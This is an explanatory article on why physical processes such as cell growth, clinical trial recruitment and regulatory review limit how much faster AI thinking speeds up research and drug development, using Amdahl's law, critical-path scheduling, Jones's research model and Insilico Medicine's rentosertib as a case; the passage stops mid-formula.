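# Physical bottlenecks and AI speed: where faster thinking changes outcomes and where it has to wait

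## What does it mean for a field to be limited by physical processes?

AI systems read and write faster than people do, and their developers keep speeding them up. How much sooner a project finishes depends on what else it has to wait for. A programmer can rewrite and test a small program within minutes, but a biologist testing an idea on a cell culture waits days for the cells to grow, and a better plan does not make them grow faster. Much of the disagreement about how quickly AI could change medicine, industry or the economy is about how much of the world's work has to wait for physical processes like this one.

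A physical domain, in the sense used here, is a field in which material or biological processes take up most of the time to a result. Drug development is one, and so are construction and most of laboratory science. A symbolic domain is a field whose work consists of producing and judging text, code, numbers or arguments, such as mathematics, software, trading or law. The definition of a physical domain turns on where the time goes and that of a symbolic domain on what the work consists of, so awkward cases remain. Litigation is symbolic work almost from end to end, yet a lawsuit can last for years, because courts have calendars. It therefore helps to ask of any delay what causes it. Five causes recur:

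- Material or biological processes run at their own rate. In biology, according to Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024 by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and experiments on people often take years.
- Human institutions and human attention are scarce. A regulator reviews a file, a judge sets a date, a senior colleague gets round to reading the draft. Institutional delay is the name for waiting that comes from rules, procedures or human decisions and not from nature.
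- New information has not arrived yet. Nobody can score a forecast of next quarter's inflation until the quarter is over and the statisticians have published.
- Computing resources run short. A research team queues for processors, or its training run occupies them for weeks.
- Software tools are slow. A suite of tests that runs for forty minutes holds up an AI system exactly as long as it holds up a person.

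Only the first of these makes a field physically limited, though real projects mix them. A clinical trial, for example, has to wait both for the disease to run its course and for an ethics board. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Money can buy more processors and a legislature can shorten a review, but neither can change how fast a tumour grows.

### Latency and throughput

Engineers distinguish latency, the time one run of a process takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of runs that finish per unit of time. Suppose a line of human cells doubles once a day. Growing a thousand cells into a million takes ten doublings, or ten days. A laboratory that runs this process in a thousand dishes instead of one raises its throughput a thousandfold, but the latency is still ten days because adding dishes doesn't make the cells divide faster.

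Extra dishes help most when the experiments don't depend on each other. A team testing a thousand unrelated compounds finishes in ten days what would have taken 27 years with a single dish. But if each experiment has to build on the result of the one before, a series of five takes fifty days and leaves most of the dishes unused, unless the team can guess the likely results and start the follow-up experiments early.

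The same distinction applies to AI systems. An AI system's speed advantage is its ability to finish a given piece of cognitive work in less calendar time than a person, and it has three parts. Faster serial thought cuts latency, because each step of an argument comes sooner after the last. Running many copies at once raises throughput. The system also needs no rest, so it can work all 168 hours of a week, 4.2 times the hours of an employee on a forty-hour contract. *Think Twice* (2013), an early essay defending the idea that AI could speed up science, lists much the same advantages, including "perfect patience, perpetual alertness". Berkman Klein Center's *Will AI take your job?* (2025) reports that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also separate speed from scale and recommend looking for the bottleneck in each.

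A thousand copies of an AI can follow up a thousand leads at once, but they cannot speed up a proof whose tenth step needs the ninth. This is one reason AI companies have begun to compete on serial speed. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) explains that AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by planning, acting, checking and correcting in a loop. Each call to the model has to wait for the previous one to end, so the delays add up. Anthropic started selling a mode with 2.5 times the usual generation speed in February 2026, and OpenAI followed in March with one at 1.5 times the usual speed.

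### How fast current systems are

Developers measure generation speed in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, or about 670 tokens (500 words) per page. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, and "Max" is the setting at which it reasons longest. Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 54 tokens per second, though another edition of the firm's table gives 45. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

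Models can run much faster on special hardware. OpenAI claims that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras chips generates up to 750 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), though only selected customers can use it so far. The fastest model overall in a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second, but it is not among the most capable.

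Reading is even faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sent models long passages from Project Gutenberg and timed how long they took to begin a reply. Based on its fitted curves, it would take GPT-6.1 Sol 15.14 seconds to read about 850,000 tokens, or nearly 1,300 pages, and GPT-6 Astra about 27 seconds.

For people, the table below assumes round figures of 240 words a minute for silent reading and 40 for typing.

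| Who or what | Speed | A4 pages in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 words per minute (assumed) | about 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) writing, per Artificial Analysis | 54 tokens per second | about 290 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writing, OpenAI's claim, per Help Net Security | up to 750 tokens per second | up to 4,050 |
| Person reading | 240 words per minute (assumed) | about 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol taking in text, per Epoch AI | 850,000 tokens in 15.14 seconds | about 300,000, with no gap between requests |

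So a leading model writes about 60 times as fast as a typist at its ordinary speed and more than 800 times as fast in its Ultrafast version, and it reads roughly 10,000 times as fast as a person. It reads faster than it writes because it can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one at a time, so even inside the machine, speed is limited by steps that must happen in sequence.

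These ratios don't yet measure how much faster a model finishes a piece of work. Epoch AI told the models to answer "OK" without thinking, so its test timed how quickly they take in text but not how quickly they understand it. Much of what a reasoning model writes is working notes that come before the answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at its Max setting takes 214 seconds to reach the first word of its reply and 19.2 minutes to complete an average task in the firm's test suite. The next setting down takes 9.4 minutes and scores 55 instead of 57, so gaining the last two points roughly doubles the time.

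Generation accounts for only part of those 19.2 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 27,000 output tokens per task, which would take eight to ten minutes to generate at 45 to 54 tokens per second. The rest of the time presumably goes to running tools and processing prompts. This split is rough because the token count comes from an earlier edition of the test than the minutes do, but it suggests that slow software already takes up a sizeable share of a fast model's time.

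Amodei's essay assumes that AI would work at "roughly 10x-100x human speed", a figure people often repeat in this debate. The assumption is part of his definition of the "powerful AI" whose effects he explores, and he restates that definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He based the figure on the systems of the time, which he estimated could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The range still fits writing on standard hardware, but it is now far too low for reading. Reading and writing speeds don't show how much sooner a laboratory, a ministry or a building site would finish its work.

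OpenAI says that with its fast mode, research teams that used to start experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning could get through several rounds in a working day. This work consists of searches, data queries, the use of connected tools and the synthesis of the results, so the teams had been waiting for software. OpenAI also uses the fast mode in incident response, where its engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment and work at the same speed as before.

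### What limits a fast thinker

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly (2008), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He replied that experiments on living things take calendar time and that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) took up the case for very rapid change. He examined whether a machine that invests its gains in faster and better thinking gets ever larger gains back, and discussed returns on speed as part of that inquiry. Yudkowsky also allows for physical delays. Even in the fastest scenario he sketches, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which need 72 hours to deliver. The dispute is over how many such waits stand between an idea and its effect, and how long each one has to be.

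Amodei tries to answer this factor by factor. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He guesses that five factors limit the returns to intelligence in the same way.

Amodei's first limit is the speed of the outside world, which includes cells and animals but also hardware, communication with people and existing software. Because experiments often have to follow one another, he thinks a project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of extra intelligence can reduce. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. The third is intrinsic complexity, his term for systems that nobody can predict far ahead,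 even with a very large computer, because small errors compound. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. His examples of technologies that worked but were held back by regulation or misplaced fear include nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical law, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit.

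This list only partly matches the five causes of waiting. Amodei's "outside world" groups biology, people and slow software, which need very different fixes. Intrinsic complexity amounts to a wait for information, because if nobody can compute the weather six weeks from now, everybody has to wait six weeks to find out. The list has no separate entry for computing resources, presumably because he has already assumed a data centre large enough to run millions of copies of the AI.

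Amodei's more contentious claim is that limits that are hard in the short run may become more malleable later. Intelligence could go into inventing a way to learn in a dish what used to require live animals, building a bigger accelerator, or improving the system of clinical trials. He expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked" but to get around more and more of these limits over time, except those set by physical law. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat today's waiting times as fixed. But the workarounds also take time, because researchers have to check a dish-based test against the animal experiments it replaces before they rely on it, and an accelerator takes years to build. Amodei says the key question is how fast the limits loosen and in what order, and he offers what he describes as educated guesses for five areas, starting with biology and health.

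### Tasks, not professions

Most jobs include both physical and symbolic work, so the distinction applies better to tasks than to occupations. In the working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide tasks by whether a person could do them remotely. By that test, all manual work is physical, but so is some highly intellectual work. Surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching all count as physical because they require a person in the room as well as a great deal of thought. AI may well improve teaching materials, for example, but someone still has to hold the class's attention. Kording and Marinescu also cite an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and infer that remote tasks plausibly make up a large share of all tasks.

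Whether a task requires physical presence doesn't determine how long it takes. An appendix operation takes about an hour, while a study of whether a diet prevents heart disease can take ten years even if its statisticians work from home. Kording and Marinescu's test identifies the tasks that software cannot take over without robots, but estimating how much time faster thinking would save also requires knowing how long each task takes and what it has to wait for. An AI system might cut the reading of a barrister's case file from two days to a few minutes and draft the argument the same morning, but the hearing would still be on the date the court had set.

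## How much does a project gain when only its thinking gets faster?

Faster thinking shortens most projects because thinking takes up part of their calendar time, though it can't bring forward a barrister's fixed hearing date. The time saved depends mostly on how large that part is, and only a little on how much faster the thinking gets.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a team spends 40 days of a 100-day project thinking (reading, planning, analysing results and deciding what to try next) and the other 60 running experiments that nobody can speed up. The thinking and the experiments never overlap. If an AI system does the thinking ten times as fast, the 40 days shrink to four and the project takes 64 days, making it about 1.56 times as fast.

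For the general case, set the original duration to 1. Let p be the share of that time that gets faster, and s the factor by which it does. The untouched part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches an upper limit of 1/(1 − p). For the 100-day project, p is 0.4, so the limit is 1.67.

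| Speed of thinking | Days of thinking | Days in total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 4 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 100 times | 0.4 | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 60 | 1.67 |

The first doubling of thinking speed saves 20 days, while going beyond a factor of ten saves at most four more. Within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, this project would finish only 3.6 days sooner at the top than at the bottom.

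Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against the hope that engineers could get very fast computers by wiring many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought designers might halve this overhead but were unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that it alone would limit the speed-up to five to seven times. His paper has no equations, but the formula gives much the same range. A sequential share of 20% limits the speed-up to 5 times, and a share of 13% limits it to about 7.5 times.

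Several scientists have since applied the law to their own work. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of a job 90 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.65 times as fast. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project's timeline. Doing both a hundred times as fast would then save less than 5% of the total time. The arithmetic is sound, but the results depend almost entirely on these shares, which neither of them measured.

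### The critical path

The shares are also easy to get wrong, because Amdahl's p is a share of calendar time, not working hours, and the two differ whenever people do things in parallel. Suppose 15 of the 40 thinking days overlap with the experiments because someone drafts the paper while the cells grow. Timesheets would still show 40 days of thinking, but the project would take 85 days instead of 100. Infinitely fast thinking would then cut it to 60 days, a gain of 1.42 instead of 1.67.

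Planners look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, because it determines how long the project takes. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, worked out the method for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. They called a job critical if delaying it delays the whole project, and a "floater" if it has time to spare.

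*Best Practice 6*, a chapter of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example about finishing the interior of a house. Laying the floors takes six days. Fitters then spend two days installing the kitchen cabinets and, at the same time, one day installing those in the laundry room. When both rooms are ready, plumbers spend three days on the fixtures. The critical path runs through the floors, the kitchen cabinets and the plumbing and lasts 11 days. The laundry room cabinets could take one day longer without delaying the project.

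Now suppose a faster crew fits the kitchen in one day. The house is ready a day earlier, after ten days. Fitting the kitchen in half a day would not get the house ready any sooner, because the plumbers now have to wait for the laundry room. Relieving one bottleneck can expose another, which is why GAO's *Critical Path Management* tells managers to recalculate the path after every update and to move people from tasks with slack to critical ones.

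In the 100-day project, too, faster thinking makes faster experiments more valuable. Before the AI system arrives, cutting the experiments from 60 days to 45 makes the project 1.18 times as fast. Afterwards, the same cut shortens the project from 64 days to 49, making it 1.31 times as fast. At least one company seems to have reached the same conclusion. Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, that claims to get from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules does the AI design. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put veterinarians on standby.

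Spending more can shorten many critical jobs, but only to a limit. Kelley and Walker gave each job a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash" duration, which no amount of money can reduce.

### Thinking faster and choosing better

So far we have assumed that the AI system does the same thinking as the people it replaced, only sooner. It might also think better, which is often worth more than speed in a field where work has to wait for experiments.

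Suppose a project needs n experiments in sequence, each building on the last. An experiment takes d days to run, and deciding on it and interpreting the result takes another t days. The total is

time = n(d + t)

Faster thinking reduces t. Choosing more promising experiments reduces n, because the researcher needs fewer of them to reach the goal. In the 100-day project, n = 10, d = 6 and t = 4.

| Change | Calculation | Days in total |
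|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × (6 + 4) | 100 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 10 × (6 + 0.4) | 64 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Half as many experiments | 5 × (6 + 4) | 50 |
| Both 10 times as fast and half as many | 5 × (6 + 0.4) | 32 |

Skipping half of the experiments saves more time than thinking infinitely fast, because each skipped experiment saves its waiting time as well as its thinking time. The break-even point is thinking's share of the total time, t/(d + t), which is 40% here, so a team that can skip four out of ten experiments finishes as early as one that thinks infinitely fast. Slower experiments lower this threshold. If each takes 30 days instead of six, the project lasts 340 days. Infinitely fast thinking saves 40 of them, which a team could match by skipping about 12% of its experiments, and skipping half saves 170.

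An AI system can also use its speed to make better choices by thinking more before each experiment. If it works ten times as fast but still takes the full four days, it does forty days' worth of thinking each time. If that extra thought cut the number of experiments from ten to six, the project would finish in less than the 64 days it takes when the AI system only thinks faster. Whether it would cut the number that much has to be tested. GPT-6 Astra gained little from its slowest setting in Artificial Analysis' tests, which suggests that the benefit of extra thought may shrink quite early, but those tests were not about choosing experiments.

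Economists have begun to model this separately. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool for better search among possible combinations, such as candidate molecules, and expect its returns to differ between stages of research. They think design aids such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, are strong, and that tools for helping generate research questions have a subtler effect. A good design aid lowers n by letting a laboratory skip candidates that would have failed. People also disagree about whether reasoning could ever bring n down to zero.

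### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law describes one project with a fixed plan. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones asks how much faster a whole field of research would advance, per dollar spent, if AI got much better. His model treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The gain depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is represented by a parameter called theta (θ).

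The parameter θ determines how the results of individual tasks combine into progress. At θ = 1, progress is their ordinary average, so an excellent result in one task makes up for a poor one in another. At θ = −1, it is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-performing task counts. Jones (2026) illustrated the difference between the two averages in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If half of a field's tasks have a productivity of one and the other half become infinitely productive, the ordinary average is infinite but the harmonic mean is two.

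In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and distributes it over the tasks so as to make the most progress. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress initially rises by the factor

η = [1 − k(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

where k is the share of research spending that goes to anything other than labour. American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds, so Jones mostly sets k to one third. With θ = −1, b is one half and the outer exponent is −2. Infinitely productive machines then raise the rate of progress by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times. Even this is generous, because much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, the gain is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44 times.

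Gains get much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines become infinitely good at all the others, the ceiling is [ρ(1 − k)]^(−1/b). That ceiling is 4 times the present rate if AI takes over 25% of human research tasks, and 225 times if it takes over 90%. Both figures also assume infinitely productive telescopes and centrifuges, so Jones warns that they would be harder to reach in practice.

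For a tenfold acceleration at θ = −1, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 80%, machines need to become only about ten times as productive. So how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones applies this to Amodei's "powerful AI" and concludes that if more than half of human research tasks cannot happen inside a computer, even millions of fast geniuses in a data centre would fall short of a tenfold acceleration.

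As θ goes to minus infinity, b goes to 1 and Jones's formula turns into

η = 1 / ((1 − k) + k/λ)

This is Amdahl's law, with k in place of p and λ in place of s. At this extreme, a field needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so the cost of one step forward is the sum of the costs of its tasks, just as the length of the 100-day project is the sum of the lengths of its stages. Making one task cheaper does not change the cost of the others. The next table compares Jones's results with the values his formulas give in this limit.

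| What becomes infinitely productive | θ = −1, per Jones | θ → −∞ (Amdahl's law) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
| All non-labour tasks | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| These plus 25% of human tasks | 4 times | 2 times |
| These plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times | 15 times |

Each figure in the middle column is the square of the one to its right because the field gains in two ways at θ = −1. In the row for all non-labour tasks, progress would rise 1.5 times if the laboratory left its spending as it was, because the machine tasks would no longer pull down the average. But the laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on those tasks, so it can move a third of its budget to the work that people do, which multiplies progress by 1.5 again. Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1 because he means the harmonic mean with the inputs held constant, which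 includes only the first gain.

The second gain exists because k is a share of spending, not time. A laboratory can move money from analysis to animal studies, but it cannot use the days it saves on analysis to make the animals age faster. Once a job has reached its crash duration, more money only pays for more runs in parallel. Jones's figures therefore suit a field with many projects under way, where progress depends on how many finish each year. For a single project whose steps must happen in sequence, Amdahl's law is the better guide, with p measured in days.

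### Where the models may mislead

Both models hold the list of tasks fixed. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people usually give a faster machine a bigger job rather than use it to finish the same job sooner. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with a sequential share of 0.4% to 0.8% on a computer with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula would limit them to speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The group enlarged the problems to suit the machine and reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 for each program.

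A research team could likewise keep to its 100 days and fill the 40 thinking days with ten times as much thought. It would then do what used to be 460 days' work, or 4.6 times as much. But that figure measures work, not results. A simulation on a finer grid is usually worth having, while a tenth reanalysis of the same data may add nothing.

The list of tasks can also grow, which can slow a project down. Jones notes that new tools may create new tasks for people, and cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computing transformed key parts of particle physics while the human share of the important tasks stayed high. One such task is checking the AI's work. Jones points out that an AI system that gets 98% of its answers right does very well in an exam, but the remaining 2% can make a whole project fail if the project's parts depend on each other.

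Theta is hard to measure, and the results are very sensitive to it. Jones relies mainly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median one. But the study estimated θ from differences between the people on a team, and nobody knows whether machines combine with people in the same way. The ceiling of 225 rises to 3,375 if θ is −1/2, a value Jones also considers, and falls to 15 in the Amdahl limit. The largest figures are therefore of little use as forecasts. The 2.25 is less sensitive, ranging only from 1.5 to about 3.4 over the same range of θ.

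Jones also offers informal evidence for strong bottlenecks. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is plausible, although he concedes that such progress is hard to measure. He suggests estimating θ directly by varying the effort put into individual research tasks in a benchmark and observing how the result changes.

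All of Jones's multiples apply to the first moments after AI improves. Later effects depend on another parameter, φ (phi), which describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and part of the initial gain wears off. With φ = −1, for example, a permanent tenfold improvement in research productivity would in the long run raise the outcome to only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it would otherwise have been. Where progress is exponential, as with computer chips or income per person, the growth rate falls back for any φ below 1. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both chips and the whole economy, so he expects a surge in AI capabilities to raise growth more at first than in the long run.

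## Why does a new drug still take years?

Drug companies record when each stage of their work begins and ends, so we can apply Amdahl's law to drug development with less guessing about each stage's share of the time. A project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that acts on the target, improve that molecule and choose one version, the preclinical candidate. After safety tests in animals, the drug goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase I, doctors test safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase II, they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

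The conventional route to a preclinical candidate takes 2.5 to 4 years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time from the start of phase I to approval at about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020. BIO (2021), the American biotechnology industry association, calculated that a drug entering phase I in that period had a 7.9% chance of approval. Drugs are least likely to pass phase II. An older analysis of 7,455 development programmes, summarised in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, found that only 30.7% of drugs got from phase II to phase III. The average success rate in phase III is 57.8%, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The table combines these figures with rough values for the two remaining success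 rates.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that passes | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | varies | Thought, chemistry, tests on cells and animals |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | about 60% | Biology, some recruitment |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 30.7% | Recruitment and biology |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 57.8% | Recruitment and biology |
| Review | 1.3 years | about 85% | Regulation |

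Only the first stage is mostly thinking, and even there chemists have to make the molecules and wait for test results. The later phases last much longer than any one trial because most drugs need several. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports averages of 1.7 trials in phase I, 2.0 in phase II and 2.8 in phase III. Between trials, companies analyse data, raise money and negotiate the next design with regulators.

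Development times also differ by disease. For drugs approved from 2020 to 2024, the health-data company IQVIA found a median of about 7.6 years from phase I to approval in infectious disease and 9.2 in immunology. Cancer drugs varied most, with the middle half taking between 5.7 and 11.8 years.

### What AI has shortened

Insilico Medicine says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a preclinical candidate, making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, an article by its scientists, gives an average of 13 months, and *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov on records of 9 to 18 months. These are all the company's own claims, as is the conventional figure it compares them with, and a company has some freedom in deciding when a project began.

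If the claims are right, AI saves one to three years. Discovery, trials and review take 13 to 14.5 years by conventional figures, excluding animal safety tests before phase I, so the whole process would be 1.08 to 1.26 times as fast. Even if discovery took no time, the process would be at most 1.38 times as fast. Zhavoronkov doesn't claim otherwise. He told reporters that once a drug has reached the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

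Faster discovery does increase throughput. Insilico Medicine has nominated 31 candidates so far, and 13 of them have clearance for human trials.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. Its scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months, and that 78 healthy people took part in a phase I trial. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the first human tests were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

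For phase IIa, the early part of phase II, investigators enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, mainly to test safety. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and the other 54 took the drug, divided equally among three dosing schedules. Side effects overall were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, but seven of the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once had serious ones, compared with three of the 17 on placebo.

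The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. AJMC gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the first figure and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the second. Combining them gives a difference of about 119 ml with a margin of error of roughly 130 ml either way, so chance could still explain it. This much uncertainty is normal for such a small trial, but phase III will need to resolve much of it.

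Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico Medicine had decided to skip phase IIb, the larger trial that usually comes next, and go directly to phase III in China. The company announced the start of phase III in July 2026. It plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Proffitt's report of the company's timetable gives September 2025 as the date for the first patient, evidently an error for 2026.

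| Step | Planned dates | Months | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Recruitment |
| Treating the last patient | to November 2029 | 12 | Biology |
| First results | to December 2029 | 1 | Thought |
| Applying for approval | to March 2030 | 3 | Thought and paperwork |
| Review | to September 2030 | 6 | Regulation |

Analysis and paperwork take four of the 48 months in this last stretch, so doing them instantly would make it only 1.09 times as fast. Recruiting patients is the longest wait. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each has to find a suitable patient roughly once every four months.

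Four years from the start of phase III to approval is also close to normal. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 4.2 years across just nine companies. If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will reach patients almost eleven years after Insilico Medicine identified the drug's target in late 2019.

### Do drugs designed with AI succeed more often?

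AI could save more time by finding drugs that fail less often, but there is little sign of this so far in the trials that matter most. In a 2024 study cited by Dubach (2026), AI-discovered drugs passed phase I 80% to 90% of the time, against a historical 40% to 65%. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, much the same as other drugs. The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by February 2026.

This pattern makes sense if AI has become good at chemistry without understanding disease much better. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, while phase II also tests whether acting on the target helps the patient. The newsletter deepphenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, cites AstraZeneca's account that after it reformed how it selected projects, they rarely failed for safety reasons any more, and the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong scientific hypothesis. Fortune's *The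 AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports a similar result from a trial by the AI drug company Recursion, whose drug for a neurovascular condition was safe but showed little evidence of working.

Andreas Bender and his co-authors, including the physician and investor David Shaywitz, reviewed the use of AI in drug R&D in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. They called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages and found that better clinical success, especially around phase II, would help most.

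The phase II success rate strongly affects how many drugs developers have to test. At the rates in the table, about 11 drugs have to enter phase I, 6.6 phase II and two phase III for each approval. If the phase II success rate rose from 30.7% to 50%, about seven drugs in phase I and four in phase II would be enough. Developers would avoid four phase I programmes per approval and the discovery work behind them. If they instead found candidates twice as fast but success rates stayed the same, they would still have to test about 11 per approval.

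Most AI work nevertheless concentrates on the earlier stages, where data are plentiful. Shaywitz notes that databases list more than a million molecules that act on a biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. He also summarises an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, who argues that AI improves quickly when feedback is fast and cheap, as it is in coding, whereas researchers may wait years to find out whether a drug helped a patient. She thinks AI has become good at making molecules for targets that often turn out to be wrong.

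Slow trials delay the evidence about AI as well as the drugs, so the poor record so far is not conclusive. Santoro (2026) writes that 2026 is the first year in which a sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reaches phase III. The group includes rentosertib and, according to MedCity News, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines. But *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) also quotes the review's response to this excuse, that many proponents had promised much shorter timelines.

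### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose they took a year. Asimov Press published a reply that attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but the transcript shows that Patel suggested it and Amodei didn't dispute it.

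Asimov Press argues that raising a trial's chance of success doesn't necessarily shorten it. AI might improve the odds by finding better candidates, but doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and follow them until the outcome is clear. Even if developers were nearly certain about a drug, its trial would not be a formality. To predict results that well, they would first need many more small, early trials in people, because today's models learn mostly from data on cells and animals.

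The essay's main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers can reproduce the disease in rats by removing their ovaries, and results in these rats predict patients' responses so well that 83.7% of phase III trials succeed. Yet a phase III trial still has to show that fewer people break bones, and fractures are fairly rare even in high-risk groups, so investigators have to wait for enough of them to occur. A trial typically involves 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

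A standard formula gives the number of fractures a trial needs:

fractures ≈ 31 / (ln r)²

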